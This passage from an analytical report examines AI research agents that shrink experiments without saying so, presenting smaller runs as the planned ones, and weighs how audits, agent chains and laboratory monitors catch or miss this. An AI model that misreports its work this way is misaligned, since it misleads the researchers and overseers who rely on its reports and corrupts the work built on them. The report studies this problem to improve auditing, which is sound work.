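Some agents have no acceptable way to report that they could not finish. If the task requires a paper, an agent that runs out of time can submit an incomplete one or present a smaller experiment as the planned one. Hans and Bilionis's gate allows an attempt to end with a documented failure but never marks it as complete, and their setup prompted the agent to continue up to ten times. This could tempt an agent to choose lenient rules for its targets. Jain and Linares give their model an explicit option to stop. The system accepts a stop once the model has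 reached the goal, or has completed at least six experiments and varied at least four kinds of settings. It rejects any claim of success if the goal has not been reached. Fujimura instructed the agents to submit failures and negative results as they were, and two of the five papers reported a negative or null main result.

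## Relying on results that agents report

An honest negative result saves other people from repeating the work. It is also the kind of result that an unreported reduction damages most.

### Negative results

A method can fail simply because the run was too small, as in the robot-grasping attempt. That agent listed its cuts, but when an agent doesn't, a reader who believes that the full experiment ran has no reason to suspect that the size of the run caused the failure.

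Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the ideas that agents test are sound, and that the full experiment gives a positive result for 80% of the sound ideas and 5% of the others. After a negative result, the chance that an idea is sound falls from 30% to 8%, so dropping it is reasonable. Now suppose the agent trains for 10 epochs instead of 100, and the shorter run detects only 20% of the sound ideas. A negative result then lowers the chance only from 30% to 27%. A reader who doesn't know the run was shortened still thinks the chance is 8%, and drops an idea that is almost as promising as it was before the test.

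Errors of this kind also tend to last. People often find out that a method doesn't work when they use it, but if they drop one that does work, they never use it, so nothing prompts them to check.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

A comparison is usually unreliable if the agent shortened only the baseline's training. If it shortened only the new method's training and that method still won, the conclusion may well hold, because the shorter training was probably a disadvantage. It could also have helped, since longer training can make a model overfit. Readers can apply this reasoning only if they know which side's training the agent shortened.

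Unreported reductions do less harm to a claim that something is possible than to a negative result, because one success is enough to support such a claim. If the classifier in the constructed example scores 80% after 10 epochs, the method can reach roughly 80%, with a wider margin of error because the test set is small. The agent can also release the trained model so that anyone with new test images can check the claim, but a negative result has no equivalent model to release.

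However, a demonstration shows only what the method that ran can do. In the tree-search project, an actor-critic method replaced tree search, so a success would not have shown what tree search can do.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an auditor compares a report with its run record and finds nothing wrong. The chance that the report still hides a reduction depends on three numbers:

- q, the share of such reports that hide a reduction
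- s, the audit's recall, or the share of hidden reductions it finds
- f, its false-alarm rate, or the share of sound reports it flags by mistake

By Bayes' rule, the remaining probability is

q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

With q = 0.3, s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, an audit of 100 reports would on average turn out like this:

| | Audit raises an alarm | Audit finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
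| Report hides a reduction | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Report is sound | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

Of the 69 reports the audit clears, six contain an unreported reduction, so the probability of one falls from 30% to about 9% when a report is cleared. It rises to 77% (24 of 31) when a report is flagged, which is a good reason to open the files but not to reject the report unread.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured q, and the recall of 0.8 is close to that of the best judge described earlier, which checked for many kinds of failure. If the auditor has only the paper and the code, recall may be below one half. If recall is s = 0.45 and q is unchanged, the remaining probability is 21%. If recall is 0.8 and q = 0.6, it is 25%.

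False alarms also affect how much a reader can trust the cleared reports. If the auditor flags half of the sound reports, a cleared report still has a 15% chance of being unsound. If it flags sound and unsound reports equally often, a clean audit gives no evidence that a report is sound. An auditor that must find a fixed number of problems could easily end up flagging both equally often.

A second audit with the same recall and false-alarm rate would lower the 9% to about 2%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first audit's. Two copies of the same model will probably overlook the same things. The formula also uses the same recall for every kind of reduction, but auditors are more likely to find a training log that ends at epoch 10 than a fallback hidden in the code. The reductions that remain are therefore mostly the kinds that are harder to find.

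### Errors that pass from one agent to the next

Agents increasingly start from results that other agents produced. In a hypothetical chain of agents, agent A compares a new training method with a baseline. It trains both for 10 epochs instead of 100, but reports accuracies of 78% for the new method and 80% for the baseline as if it had run all 100. With the full training, the new method would have reached 94% and the baseline 92%.

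Agent B is looking for promising ideas. It reads A's report and drops the new method.

Agent C is working on a different method. To save time, it copies the baseline's 80% from A's report instead of training the baseline again. It trains its own method for the full 100 epochs and gets 88%. It reports an eight-point improvement, although its method is four points worse than a properly trained baseline. Agent D then builds on C's method.

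A's reduction has now made the best of the three methods look bad and the worst look good. If someone audits C's experiment, every setting in the report will match the plan and the log, because C made no reduction. The auditor can find the mistake only by tracing the 80% back to A's run. C could have avoided the mistake by training the baseline itself, but that takes another full run, which an agent short of time has a reason to skip.

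Suppose a conclusion depends on five earlier reports, each of which has passed an audit that leaves a 9% chance of a hidden reduction. The chance that at least one report contains a hidden reduction is about 37%. Without audits, if the chance for each report is 30%, it rises to 83%. These figures assume that the reports are independent, but agents built on the same model may make the same cuts. Fewer conclusions would then be affected, but several reports behind the same conclusion could be wrong together, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence that they are right.

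### How much laboratories rely on agents

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but does none of the measured work fully autonomously.

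Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work rests largely on what AI systems reported. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

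OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the available computing power had also grown. People still judge which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

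OpenAI's researchers also increasingly use agents for technical help and for monitoring runs. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Using agents saves time, but fewer colleagues may then hear that a run ran out of memory and how someone fixed it.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also found heavy use of AI at Anthropic. METR had access to the company's internal data for about 11 weeks. It found that humans remain in control and use AI mostly as a research assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as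 productive, but people may judge their own productivity badly. If output did grow that much while the time for checking stayed the same, each result would get a twelfth of the checking time it got before.

Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### What the laboratories check

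Anthropic says that about 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any one time, and that a monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. Humans therefore see about one in every one to two million.

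These systems look for dangerous behaviour, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as immediate threats and behaviours that develop gradually across several agents. Lowering a batch size from 256 to 32 is not dangerous in this sense, and neither is writing a false methods section afterwards, so these systems are not designed to catch either. A laboratory could therefore monitor every action and still not know whether its agents' reports match their runs.

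OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and counted only tasks for which it could find the true outcome. It doesn't explain how the classifier treated tasks that agents had completed at a reduced size, or describe any routine comparison of agents' reports with their logs. Both companies may do more internally than they publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

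### How human researchers compare

Human researchers also leave changes out of their papers, and studies in some fields have measured how often. *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2016) examined experiments from a grant programme that makes the questionnaires and data public. About 40% of the published studies did not report all their experimental conditions, and about 70% left out some of the outcomes measured.

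In medicine, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked 67 clinical trials published in five leading journals against their registered plans. Fifty-eight of the trials had discrepancies that called for a correction letter, and there were about five undeclared added outcomes per trial on average.

Asking the authors may not help much. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues asked researchers whether their trials had unreported outcomes, and 42 of the 49 who answered said no, despite evidence to the contrary. The confession experiments described earlier suggest that a language model may be more willing to admit omissions, at least when it isn't penalized for it.

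None of these figures is comparable with the 72.1% of AutoResearchEval attempts in which the code differed from the claimed method, because the human studies counted missing outcomes and conditions in psychology and medicine, not shortened training runs in machine learning. They do show that published human work also has substantial reporting problems.

Unreported reductions may also bias results differently from selective reporting. Franco and colleagues found that reported effects were about twice as large as unreported ones, so readers of such papers have a reason to discount positive results. An agent that reduces an experiment because of a memory error often does so before seeing any result. The reduction can hurt either the new method or the baseline, so readers don't know which way to correct.

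A careless human researcher affects their own papers and perhaps those of a few students, but thousands of copies of one model can share the same careless habit. A developer who trains the habit out of the model can also remove it from all the copies at once. Agents work quickly, so several can build on a false result before a person has read the first report.

Agents are also harder to hold accountable than human authors, who can lose their reputation over a false methods section and be questioned about it years later. Once an agent's session ends, any later copy has no record of the experiment except the files. Responsibility has to lie with the person or organisation that publishes the result, who may never have opened the log.

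### When agents' work could be easier to audit

Agents' work could become easier to audit than people's. Human researchers try things that they never write down, whereas a harness can store every command an agent issues and all the output. An auditor can also give the same files to a fresh copy of the model and ask for a new report, which isn't possible with a human author.

Checking results is also getting easier. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, an AI model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results by rerunning everything. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the results in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. These skills would let an AI auditor rerun far more experiments than human reviewers have time for.

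But a rerun only checks whether the code produces the reported number. To find a reduction, the auditor must still compare the report with a protected plan and an automatic log of the kind described earlier.

The auditor needs access to both, which outsiders rarely have. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access can matter. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR saw a private version of a risk report and other internal data, and judged that the public version "overall understates" how fast AI development at the company was accelerating. Readers of METR's own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also had limited access, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes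 METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

The same objection would apply to the logs of a laboratory's most important experiments, so even if complete logs exist, they may not help outsiders verify the published results. Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators' announced tasks are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. Comparing individual research reports with the runs they describe would be an additional task.

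Auditors could check a random sample of reports instead of all of them. If they found reductions in 30 out of 100, the true share would probably lie between about 21% and 39%, before any correction for the auditors' own mistakes. To estimate those mistakes, a laboratory could plant known reductions in some reports and mix them with reports of runs it has fully verified. The auditors' results on this mixture would give s and f for the kinds of reduction planted, and the laboratory could use these to correct the result from the random sample and estimate q.
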